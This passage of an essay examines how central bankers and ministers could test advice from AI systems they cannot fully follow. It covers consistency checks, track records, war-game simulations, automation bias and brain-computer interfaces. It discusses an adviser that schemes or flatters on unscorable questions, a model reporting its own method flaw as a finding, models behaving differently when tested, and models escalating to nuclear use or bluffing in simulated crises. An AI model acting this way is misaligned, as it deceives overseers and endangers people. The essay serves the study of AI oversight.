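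The results justify using the best AI systems for routine economic forecasts. They don't show that an AI would forecast better than the bank's own economists, who know more than superforecasters about some of these questions. Even if one did, that would not show that it could predict the effects of a cut.

### Finding errors without the right answers

The bank can still test the AI's answers about the cut for contradictions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this way of finding errors when nobody knows the right answers. They asked models related questions whose answers had to fit together, and found contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal judgement. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that a sporting record would get worse and then better, although records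 can only improve.

Suppose the AI tells the bank there is a 40% chance that inflation will be above 3% next year, and a fresh copy of the AI says there is a 75% chance that it will be 3% or below. The two probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong by 7.5 points or more, whatever happens to inflation.

The bank can run the same kind of check on a choice it will never make. It asks for the chance of a recession if it cuts, and gets 30%. It then asks what would happen if it cut and oil prices rose sharply (60%), what would happen if it cut and they didn't (20%), and how likely a sharp rise would be after a cut (50%). The last three answers imply that the chance of a recession is

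0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%.

So at least one of the four answers is wrong, even though the bank can't tell which one and may never cut. The bank should send the questions to separate copies in a random order, so that no copy can adjust one answer to match another.

Some checks depend on economics as well as logic. If the AI says that a half-point cut would raise inflation less than a quarter-point cut would, this looks like a mistake, but a clever model of expectations might explain it. The bank would then again have to judge an argument it may not be able to follow.

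Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Someone who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question always gives probabilities that add up to 100%. The checks will also catch fewer errors as systems improve, because a better reasoner can stay consistent even when it starts from a false assumption. They are therefore most useful for rejecting answers.

### Choosing a way of reasoning

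Carl Shulman, who works on the future of AI, has proposed a way to choose which AI systems to trust on questions whose answers people can't check. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes the proposal. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more weight to intuitions, to simple theories or to fitting the data closely. They would then see which systems did best in fields where people can check the answers, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask those systems the questions that people can't check. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several successful systems to reduce the effect of any one system's peculiarities.

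The essay is about philosophy, but the plan may suit economics better. The question of whether a cut would have raised inflation to 3% has a definite answer, even if nobody can observe it, and the answer depends on the same households and firms as the questions the bank can score. In moral philosophy, people disagree about what counts as a right answer.

Picking the best of many systems rewards luck, though this is a small technical problem. If 20 systems each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the top scorer on 119 questions will typically get about 87% right. Developers can correct for this by testing the winner again on new questions.

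Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about uncheckable ones. Looking for simple theories that fit the data may be enough in physics, while moral questions may require starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan still gets about as close to the right answers as people can get. A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought disagreed, arguing that people can also examine how the two kinds of question differ, allow for the differences, and judge whether the system's basic rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agreed to add test cases from uncheckable fields where people are already confident of the answer.

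The reader has the stronger argument, at least for economics, because the bank knows quite well how its two kinds of question differ. Forecasting inflation mostly means recognising patterns, while advising on a rate cut means predicting the effect of an action. The two systems that agreed about holding rates and disagreed about cutting them would score equally on any test that used only forecasting questions. So the bank should choose test questions about the effects of actions. It could ask each system to predict the results of randomised trials before they are published, such as trials of cash grants or job training, where a comparison group shows roughly what would have happened otherwise. These trials are still an imperfect match for a rate cut, since a grant to a few villages barely changes the national economy, while an interest rate affects everyone at once.

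### Skill where feedback is slow

AI also seems to improve fastest where feedback is quick, because developers can train a model on thousands of answers that a computer grades immediately. A record on such questions could therefore make a system look better than it is on questions with slower feedback.

Some evidence for this comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gave leading models tasks from its own work. The October round used six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, and one attempt at each task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for its staff. The models did better at well-defined tasks, such as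 coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement.

In an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An AI that made a similar mistake with economic data might present a flaw in its own method as a discovery about inflation, and a central bank that couldn't follow the analysis would have trouble noticing.

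*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the newer models met the standard for employees either. They included the top two models on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so leading the benchmarks did not guarantee acceptable work.

Baig, Joren and Benton found that AI models are similarly weak at judging research ideas. Their test, TASTE, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that such researchers get 77% right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and the weakest did no better than chance. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Newer versions of Fable have come out since.

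These gaps may well close. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. But people can recognise good work on all these tasks, so developers can find the weaknesses and train against them. Nobody can do that directly for advice on what a rejected interest-rate cut would have achieved.

### When the AI knows nobody can check

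Relying on the record also means assuming that the AI tries equally hard to be right whether or not anyone can score its answers. A Schemer, in Cotra's sense, might forecast inflation honestly for years and mislead the bank only about the effects of an interest rate cut. A Sycophant might do something similar without any plan, because on unscored questions its only reward is the reader's approval. In both cases, the scored forecasts would look the same as an honest system's.

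If the AI is only modestly more accurate than the staff, even a small chance of deliberate deception can cancel its advantage. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time when honest and the staff are right 70% of the time. By the earlier formula, the AI's answer is more likely to be right than the staff's only if the chance of deception is below 1 − 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. Thirty years of accurate inflation forecasts would establish the 80%, but would do little to show that the chance of deception is below 12.5% on a question the bank can't score.

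The bank can make it harder for the AI to tell which answers count. Before deciding, it can ask for forecasts under every option and hide which way the committee is leaning. It can also mix in questions about other countries' decisions that have been taken but not yet announced. These precautions fail if the AI can guess the decisions, which a system that predicts economies well can probably do.

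It is safer to act in steps. The bank could cut by a quarter of a point instead of a half, after the AI and the staff have each written down what they expect in the following months. Inflation may take a year or more to respond, but the exchange rate, mortgage lending and business borrowing respond sooner. If they move as the AI predicted but the staff did not, the bank has some evidence about the effects of a cut, and it can cut again. If they don't, it can reverse the cut at a later meeting. The ministers' adviser, however, recommends the full two points at once because it predicts that a gradual rise would fail, so trying a small rise first would mean rejecting its advice.

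## How could a leader test an AI's advice on war?

Advice about war is unusually hard to test, and mistakes in war are often irreversible. A government can't take back an attack the way a central bank can reverse a small rate cut at a later meeting.

Comparable cases are rare. With the earlier figures, an adviser that is right 95% of the time needs about 14 scored answers to show it is better than staff who are right 70% of the time. A country with one serious crisis every three years would need about 42 years to collect them. Predictions about troop movements can be scored more often, but making them is a different skill from knowing how to prevent a war.

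An AI's advice on war is hard to test because much of the evidence is secret and the opponent may have planted some of it. In 1944 the Allies used dummy tanks and fake radio traffic to make Germany expect the main invasion at Calais. A very capable AI should be harder to fool, but a leader who can't follow its reasoning can't tell whether it has detected a deception. An opponent that knew the leader followed the AI's advice could also work out what evidence makes the AI recommend withdrawal, and then supply that evidence. The leader may also have only minutes to decide.

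### How armed forces use AI now

Most uses of AI that armed forces have made public are narrower than advice on whether to fight. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps the US military identify targets. Before 2026, 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

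Other uses in that war were less directly about attacking. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the head of US Air Force special operations credited an AI tool with saving aircraft. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts also prototyped dozens of apps with staff at US Transportation Command.

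Commanders can use the time AI saves them to check targets or to attack more of them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington where critics raised this concern. If each target takes ten minutes to check, 20 people who spend their entire eight-hour shifts checking can check 960 a day.

### Language models in simulated crises

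Nobody can start a war to test an AI's advice, so researchers use simulations. An early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack.

All five models tested escalated at first, even when the simulation began without a conflict. In some runs, the researchers' escalation score rose by more than 50% in a single day, and they found no reliably predictable pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, and gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one nuclear attack.

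Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results for 12 later models. It adds that there is still no way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced its own, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, although simulated accidents caused it twice more. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

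Two of Payne's results show how an adviser's record can mislead. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Claude's honesty at low levels of escalation was also a poor guide to its honesty at higher levels. It did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels, but usually went further than it had announced at higher ones.

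The rules of the game may explain part of this behaviour. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so conceding meant losing territory. The rules also encouraged bluffing by separating announcements from actions. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Newer models have since replaced all three.

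In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait, and asked three OpenAI models to simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another, so a model like these would be a poor substitute for a cabinet debate.

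The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so the experts' choices can't be used to grade the models. The study shows that the models behaved differently from the experts, but not which group would give better advice.

Simulations are better at showing that a model's advice changes when it shouldn't. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis, or just running it again, changed models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English and tests whether using other languages makes models more restrained.

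The ministers could try this with their own adviser by describing the strait to fresh copies of the adviser with the countries' names swapped, with and without a deadline, and in two languages. If the recommendation changes while the facts stay the same, they have good reason to distrust it. As with the bank's consistency checks, passing is weaker evidence than failing. The adviser might also recognise the test, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that testing can change how models judge war.

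### Doubting the machine and trusting it

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov couldn't follow the system's reasoning in the time he had, but he had other grounds for doubt. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. A surprise attack was also unlikely to begin with. If there is a 1% chance of an attack before the alarm, and the system is right 95% of the time whether or not an attack is under way, the chance after the alarm is still only

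(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 16%.

Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system trusted it when it mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles. One battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and another shot down a US Navy jet, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both human and machine failures, including an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings. The crews also had less time than Petrov, and believed a missile might be coming towards them.

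People can also be wrong to doubt the machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer.

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, but the result suggests that a leader with some background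 in AI may be more easily swayed than one with very little.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, the cadets adopted about 8% of the AI's wrong answers and the public about 18%. The cadets' training may explain the difference, though the experiment can't prove it.

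The cadets were apparently no better than the public at accepting right advice. By the study's count, they rejected it in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public. Those figures are probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that they include people who kept a right answer when the AI agreed with it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how often people accept wrong advice than of how often they reject right advice.

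### How sure must a leader be?

Imagine that the ministers' adviser gives a different warning: the rival will attack the fleet tonight, and the government should destroy the launchers first. The general staff think no attack is coming. The ministers judge that striking without cause would be as bad as 100 on some scale, and failing to stop a real attack as bad as 40. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, striking is better than waiting when

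40 × *p* > 100 × (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 100 ÷ 140, or about 71%.

Given the earlier accuracy figures, when the staff dispute a warning, it is 89% likely to be right if the adviser is certainly honest, and 72% likely if there is a 10% chance that the adviser is misleading them. At 89%, striking is clearly better, with an expected loss of 11 compared with 35.6 for waiting. At 72%, the expected losses are 28 and 28.8, so striking is only slightly better. Waiting becomes better once the chance of deception passes about 10.1%, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

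Both percentages also assume that an attack was 50% likely beforehand. If it was only 20% likely, a warning would be 67% likely to be right even if the adviser were certainly honest, and the ministers should wait. How sure they need to be also depends on the stakes. If a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war and the ministers rated that mistake at 1,000, they would need to be 96% sure.

Ignoring the adviser isn't safe either. If the ministers ignored 100 warnings that were each 89% likely to be right, they would expect 89 real attacks, with a total harm of 3,560. If they acted on all 100, they would expect 11 wrongful strikes, with a total harm of 1,100.

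### Checking the warning

When the figures are as close as 28 and 28.8, more evidence is very useful. The ministers should start by checking a premise the warning depends on, using intelligence that hasn't passed through the adviser. Suppose the rival must fuel its missiles before an attack. A reconnaissance aircraft would see fuel trucks 90% of the time if an attack were coming and 30% if it weren't, because the rival also holds exercises. Seeing the trucks would raise the chance of an attack from 72% to 89%, while not seeing them would lower it to 27%.

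If the ministers strike only when the aircraft sees trucks, their expected loss falls from 28 to about 11. The check takes time, and a real attack might come first, but waiting is worthwhile unless the chance of that is above about 64%. They might also lose the aircraft. And if the rival parks decoy trucks, so that the aircraft would see trucks about 65% of the time even with no attack coming, a sighting raises the chance of an attack only to 78%.

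If the ministers have a few days before they must decide, they can ask the adviser for predictions that can be checked in that time. These should be events that the adviser expects and the general staff don't. Suppose the adviser gives a 95% chance that the rival will recall its merchant ships by Thursday, and the staff say 40%. If the rival does recall them, the odds that the adviser's view is right rather than the staff's rise by a factor of about 2.4.

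Predictions like these can expose mistakes but not deception. Even if the ministers ruled out every honest mistake, the 10% suspicion of deception would leave the warning only 79% likely to be right. Waiting also gives the rival more time to prepare, and the ministers may reject a correct warning because one prediction happened to fail.

Consulting a second, separately built system could help with both error and deception. Leaving deception aside, suppose the second system is also right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent of the first system's, its agreement raises the chance that the warning is right from 89% to more than 99%. If shared training makes it repeat half of the first system's errors, the chance rises only to about 94%.

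Payne's games suggest that models from different developers can share a bias. None of the three models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ever made a concession. Either the rules or similar training could have caused this. Rivera and colleagues suspect that models learn to escalate from texts on international relations, which cover how conflicts grow more than how they calm down. If three systems all advised the ministers to stand firm over the strait, their agreement might provide little more evidence than one system's advice. If the ministers' adviser has the same bias, its advice to withdraw deserves extra weight because it goes against that bias.

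Consulting a second system also requires showing secret intelligence to another developer's machine, and the second system will sometimes be wrong when the first is right. If two such systems made independent errors, ministers who acted only when both agreed would avoid 95% of the first system's mistakes but also reject 5% of its right advice.

### Taking a step that can be undone

The ministers don't have to choose between striking and doing nothing. They could move the fleet out of range of most of the launchers. If this costs 5 whatever happens, and reduces the harm from a real attack from 40 to 25, the expected costs are:

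| Chance that the attack is real | Strike | Wait | Move the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 72% | 28 | 28.8 | 23 |
| 89% | 11 | 35.6 | 27.3 |

Moving the fleet is the best choice when the chance of an attack is between 33% and 76%. A warning of doubtful honesty, which puts the chance at 72%, therefore no longer justifies a strike, though a warning that is certainly honest still does because it puts the chance at 89%. At 89%, moving the fleet would lead to more than twice the losses, on average, of following the advice.

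The rival might also misread the move. In one of Payne's games, Claude warned that each side could mistake the other's defensive preparations for preparations to strike first. If moving the fleet had a one in ten chance of provoking an attack that the rival hadn't planned, the expected loss at 72% would rise only from 23 to 23.7. It would rise much more if the provoked attack grew into a full war.

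In the original dispute, the ministers could take the equivalent step by keeping the warships a day's sail from the strait instead of bringing them home. They could then send the ships back if the rival's behaviour contradicted the adviser's predictions. But the rival might seize the strait in the meantime, or still see the ships as a threat, so the compromise could lose the strait without preventing the war. Before choosing it, the ministers should ask the adviser and the general staff how likely each outcome is.

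### Keeping the decision about aims

The 100 and the 40 are value judgements, so the ministers should set them before they hear what the adviser recommends. Otherwise, the adviser may choose them. Payne found that two models made similar judgements without being told to. GPT-5.2, in games without a deadline, seemed to prioritize avoiding escalation over winning, while Claude accepted a high risk of escalation to avoid looking weak.

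Stating the aims doesn't ensure that a model will apply them as intended. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

It is therefore safer to ask the adviser for probabilities and do the final calculation separately. If it gives a 65% chance of an attack and still recommends striking over waiting, its recommendation makes sense only if a wrongful strike is less than 1.9 times as bad as a missed attack. The ministers said 2.5 times, so they can reject the recommendation without disputing the forecast. But this check won't reveal an adviser that has raised its probability to 75% to get a strike approved. It also won't help if the ministers chose 2.5 in a panic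 and would have chosen a lower figure with another day to think.

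## Could a brain-computer interface close the gap?

Nothing the ministers have tried so far changes their own abilities. Some technologists hope to raise people's abilities by connecting their brains to computers. A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into words or commands, and some interfaces also send signals back to the brain. The ones in use today help people who can't speak or move, which is a very different task from helping a minister judge an argument.

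### What present interfaces do

Casey Harrell has ALS, which has left him paralysed and very hard to understand when he speaks. In 2023 a surgeon placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When Harrell tries to say something, the electrodes pick up the activity of the neurons that would normally move his mouth. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into the most likely words.

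*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, some of them after he had corrected them, but only 53% came out exactly right the first time.

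Formal tests with other participants have reached higher speeds, with many more errors. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives the error rates for the two fastest results here:

| Participant | Words per minute | Wrong words | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell, trying to speak aloud | 31 | Under 1% | 125,000 words |
| Harrell, mouthing silently | 50 | 3.5% | 125,000 words |
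| Second participant | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 words |
| Third participant | 78 | 25% | 1,024 words |

For comparison, people type about 36 words a minute on a phone and talk at about 160, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

Harrell can also move a cursor by imagining hand movements, at 2.9 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

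These systems mostly decode attempts to move, and they do much worse with words that people only imagine saying. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, the error rate for imagined sentences was 26% to 54% for two people using the full vocabulary. Decoding from outside the skull is also less accurate. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system that used magnetic brain scans to decode what healthy volunteers were typing and got 29% of the characters wrong.

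Nearly all of this work is still experimental. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that in November 2026 US regulators let Musk's company, Neuralink, start a pivotal trial, the kind of late-stage study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then. A competitor, Paradromics (2026), announced in September that its first participant had talked to her grandchildren by phone in her own words. The same month, NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) described a University of California, San Francisco, system that decodes speech and gestures together. Harrell's trial, BrainGate2, was still enrolling in June, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man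 living with ALS* (2026).

China has gone further. *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026) reports that the country's regulator approved an implant from the company Neuracle for clinical use in March. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January with the more distant aim of reaching neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

### Writing information in

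Harrell's implant only reads signals from the brain, and the ministers would need one that sends information into it. So far, interfaces that write to the brain have produced only simple sensations. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which brain stimulation gave a person a sense of touch from a robotic arm, which helped them control the arm.

Sight has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point out that after decades of work on electrode implants in the eye, every patient was still legally blind. In a trial published in 2025, a newer kind of retinal implant helped some people with macular degeneration read letters and words. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a human vision trial as "upcoming", and the company has so far tested its visual implant in a blind cat.

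Sending someone an idea would be a different kind of problem. Engineers know roughly where to stimulate the brain to make a person feel a touch on one finger, but nobody knows what to stimulate to make a minister understand why a rival general would see withdrawal as weakness. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so there is no common format for copying a thought into someone's head. Jiang similarly argues that a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and hearing, so stimulation might speed up practice but probably couldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether anyone could write facts or abstract concepts into a brain.

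### The case for merging with AI

Musk founded Neuralink partly because of AI. In a remark that Zheng and Meister quote, he said its long-term purpose was to let people be "symbiotic with AI", because typing is far too slow for communicating with a computer. On this view, an AI system can think and write far faster than people can read or reply, so people will fall behind without a faster link. A faster link would let them ask more questions, take in more of the answers and step in sooner.

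A brain-computer interface could help somewhat, since people often supervise AI systems badly because they have too little time. But they can get much of the gain without surgery by speaking instead of typing. A minister takes 67 seconds to type a 40-word question at phone speed and 15 seconds to say it aloud, so an interface that took no time at all would save only 15 seconds compared with speech.

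A faster link would also be a one-time gain, while the amount of AI work to supervise would keep growing. If people could communicate ten times faster but that work doubled every year, its growth would cancel the gain in about three years and four months.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in about a billion, and they don't think the fingers are what limits the rate. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second.

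A better test of Musk's claim is a task in which the hands hardly matter. In one kind of Rubik's cube competition, people study the cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it from memory. A record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, and picking out one of them takes about 65 bits, so the competitor took in

65 ÷ 5.5 = 11.8 bits a second.

That is close to the typist's rate, even though the competitor was mostly looking. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

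The figure of 10 bits a second is very rough. Their own table ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 39 for speech. Angle puts the limit at less than 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Angle runs Paradromics, which promotes faster implants, but even that limit would rule out the enormous gains Musk has in mind. By the typist's measure, Harrell's 56 words a minute is 4.7 bits a second, so his interface could become several times faster before it reached the limit.

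Another criticism is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). The omission matters for controlling a robotic leg, but less for judging an argument, which people do mostly by conscious thought, one step at a time.

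Jiang raises the more difficult problem that all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so the results can't rule out faster thought that is never expressed. Jiang doubts that such thought exists, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed, but treats the question as open.

Even if Zheng and Meister are right, the rate is a poor guide to how good a judgement is. "Accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit, which a person could send in a tenth of a second, but the ministers might need weeks to decide which to send.

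### Reading a million words

Bostrom's objection to the merger, which doesn't depend on the 10-bit estimate, is that getting more data into the brain would do little for people's thinking unless the parts that interpret it improved as well. The eyes already send the brain millions of bits a second, and a large part of the brain is specialised for making sense of them.

Suppose the adviser supports its advice with an argument a million words long. At 250 words a minute, a minister would need 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, to read it. An interface that doubled the reading speed would cut this to about 33 hours. If the minister could judge every step and lacked only time, this would be a real improvement and might let the minister finish before the rival's brigades arrived.

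If the argument has 10,000 steps and the minister can't follow 100 of them, reading twice as fast only gets the minister to those 100 steps sooner. If the conclusion depends on all 100, the minister has no more reason to accept it after 33 hours of reading than after 67.

Thinking takes time too. If the minister needs another 200 hours to work through the steps after 67 hours of reading, the whole task takes 267 hours, and a link that delivered the text instantly would save only a quarter of that. The adviser's actual argument is forty pages, perhaps 16,000 words, which takes a little over an hour to read. The ministers have already read it and still can't follow all of it.

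### Adding reasoning ability

A more ambitious proposal is a link that makes people better at reasoning. It could do this in two quite different ways.

One approach is to improve what the person's own brain can do. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. An implant that let someone hold and compare five lines of argument at once might help them follow steps they previously could not. The resulting judgement would be theirs, much as it would be after a good education. None of the trials described above tests anything like this.

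The other way is to attach an AI system that does the extra reasoning. Suppose the defence minister has an implant connected to the adviser, thinks about the strait, and becomes convinced that the ships should leave. If the minister can go through the reasons and see that they hold, the link has helped, perhaps by making them easier to understand. But if the minister just feels sure, the minister is deferring to the adviser's conclusion, although it may feel like thinking.

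Harrell's system already has a small version of this problem, because a language model helps choose his words. One sentence it produced was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which Harrell rated as mostly correct. He can catch such errors because he knows what he was trying to say, and he corrected about 13% of his sentences. Jiang argues that a decoded signal should count as a person's own expression only if the person has selected and confirmed it. That works for speech, because the person can compare the output with what they meant to say, but the minister has no independent version of the adviser's conclusion to compare it with and so could confirm it without checking anything.

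On the earlier figures, an honest adviser's answer is 98% likely to be right when a separate minister agrees with it and 89% likely when the minister disagrees, so the minister knows when to be more careful. If the link makes the minister adopt every answer the adviser gives, the pair is right 95% of the time, the same as if the minister had always deferred. But because they never disagree, the minister can no longer tell which answers are riskier.

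Manipulation would also be harder to notice. If the adviser started giving deliberately wrong answers 30% of the time, a separate minister who kept forming independent views would disagree with it on about 43% of questions instead of 32%, and the increase would be obvious over a few hundred questions. A merged minister would see no change, and thinking harder about whether something was wrong wouldn't help much, because the adviser would be doing part of the thinking. The minister would have the same trouble noticing if the company that makes the implant changed its software, or if the rival state found a way in.

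A government could partly protect itself by leaving some ministers without implants and having them write down their views first. It would then rely on those ministers to check the people who have implants.

### Relying on tools we don't understand

The best reply is that people already depend on things they can't follow. Most people who use a calculator couldn't explain how it works. Nobody can inspect the neurons behind their own hunches, yet a doctor whose hunches are usually correct is right to use them. If an added part has been reliable for years, it seems arbitrary to distrust it just because it is made of silicon.

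In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role for him as memory does for other people. By the same argument, an AI system that someone consulted constantly and trusted automatically might be part of that person's mind.

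The reply shows that relying on something you can't follow isn't irrational in itself. It may even show that the merged minister's conclusion is in some sense the minister's own. But if somebody changed an address in Otto's notebook, Otto would go to the wrong place, whether or not the notebook was part of his mind. Similarly, calling the adviser part of the minister's mind doesn't make its advice on the strait more reliable.

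Calculators deserve trust because people have checked them against one another, and by hand, on the same kind of sums they are used for. They also have no aims, and nobody gains by making one give wrong answers. A linked AI system could earn some of the same trust through a long record on questions whose answers people can check. But that record would give the ministers just as much reason to trust answers they read on a screen.

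### What would show that an interface improves judgement?

To test whether a brain-computer interface helps people evaluate an AI system's conclusions, researchers would need to compare people who use the system through the interface with people who use it on a screen. Both groups would get the same questions and the same amount of time, and only the researchers would know the right answers. The important result would be how many of the system's wrong answers each group rejected, and how many of its right answers they rejected. Faster typing or a higher score wouldn't be enough, because people would also score higher if they copied a better system's answers.

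Suppose people using a screen reject 20% of the wrong answers, and the link is supposed to raise this to 50%. By the usual sample-size formula, each group would need to judge about 31 wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false positive. A system that is right 95% of the time would take 620 questions to make that many mistakes, so researchers would probably plant some wrong answers. They would need more wrong answers if a few participants made most of the judgments, since one person's mistakes tend to be alike.

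The system should argue as persuasively as it can for some of the planted errors, and the participants should agree beforehand that this may happen. If linked participants rejected more of these errors than the screen group did, while accepting at least as many right answers, the interface would have improved their judgement. Testing them again with the link switched off would show whether they had learned anything they could use without it.

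## Could training make people better judges?

Training needs no surgery, and people keep what they learn when the computer is off. It might make the ministers better at reasoning in general, so that they could follow more of the forty pages, or it might teach them how to test advice that they still can't follow.

### Brain training

Psychologists who study training distinguish near transfer, which is improvement on tasks closely related to those practised, from far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike them. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of a memory exercise in which people watch a series of items and say whether each matches the item two places earlier. Getting better at the version with three places would be near transfer, and scoring higher on an IQ test would be far transfer. Only far transfer would help the ministers judge an argument about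 a strait.

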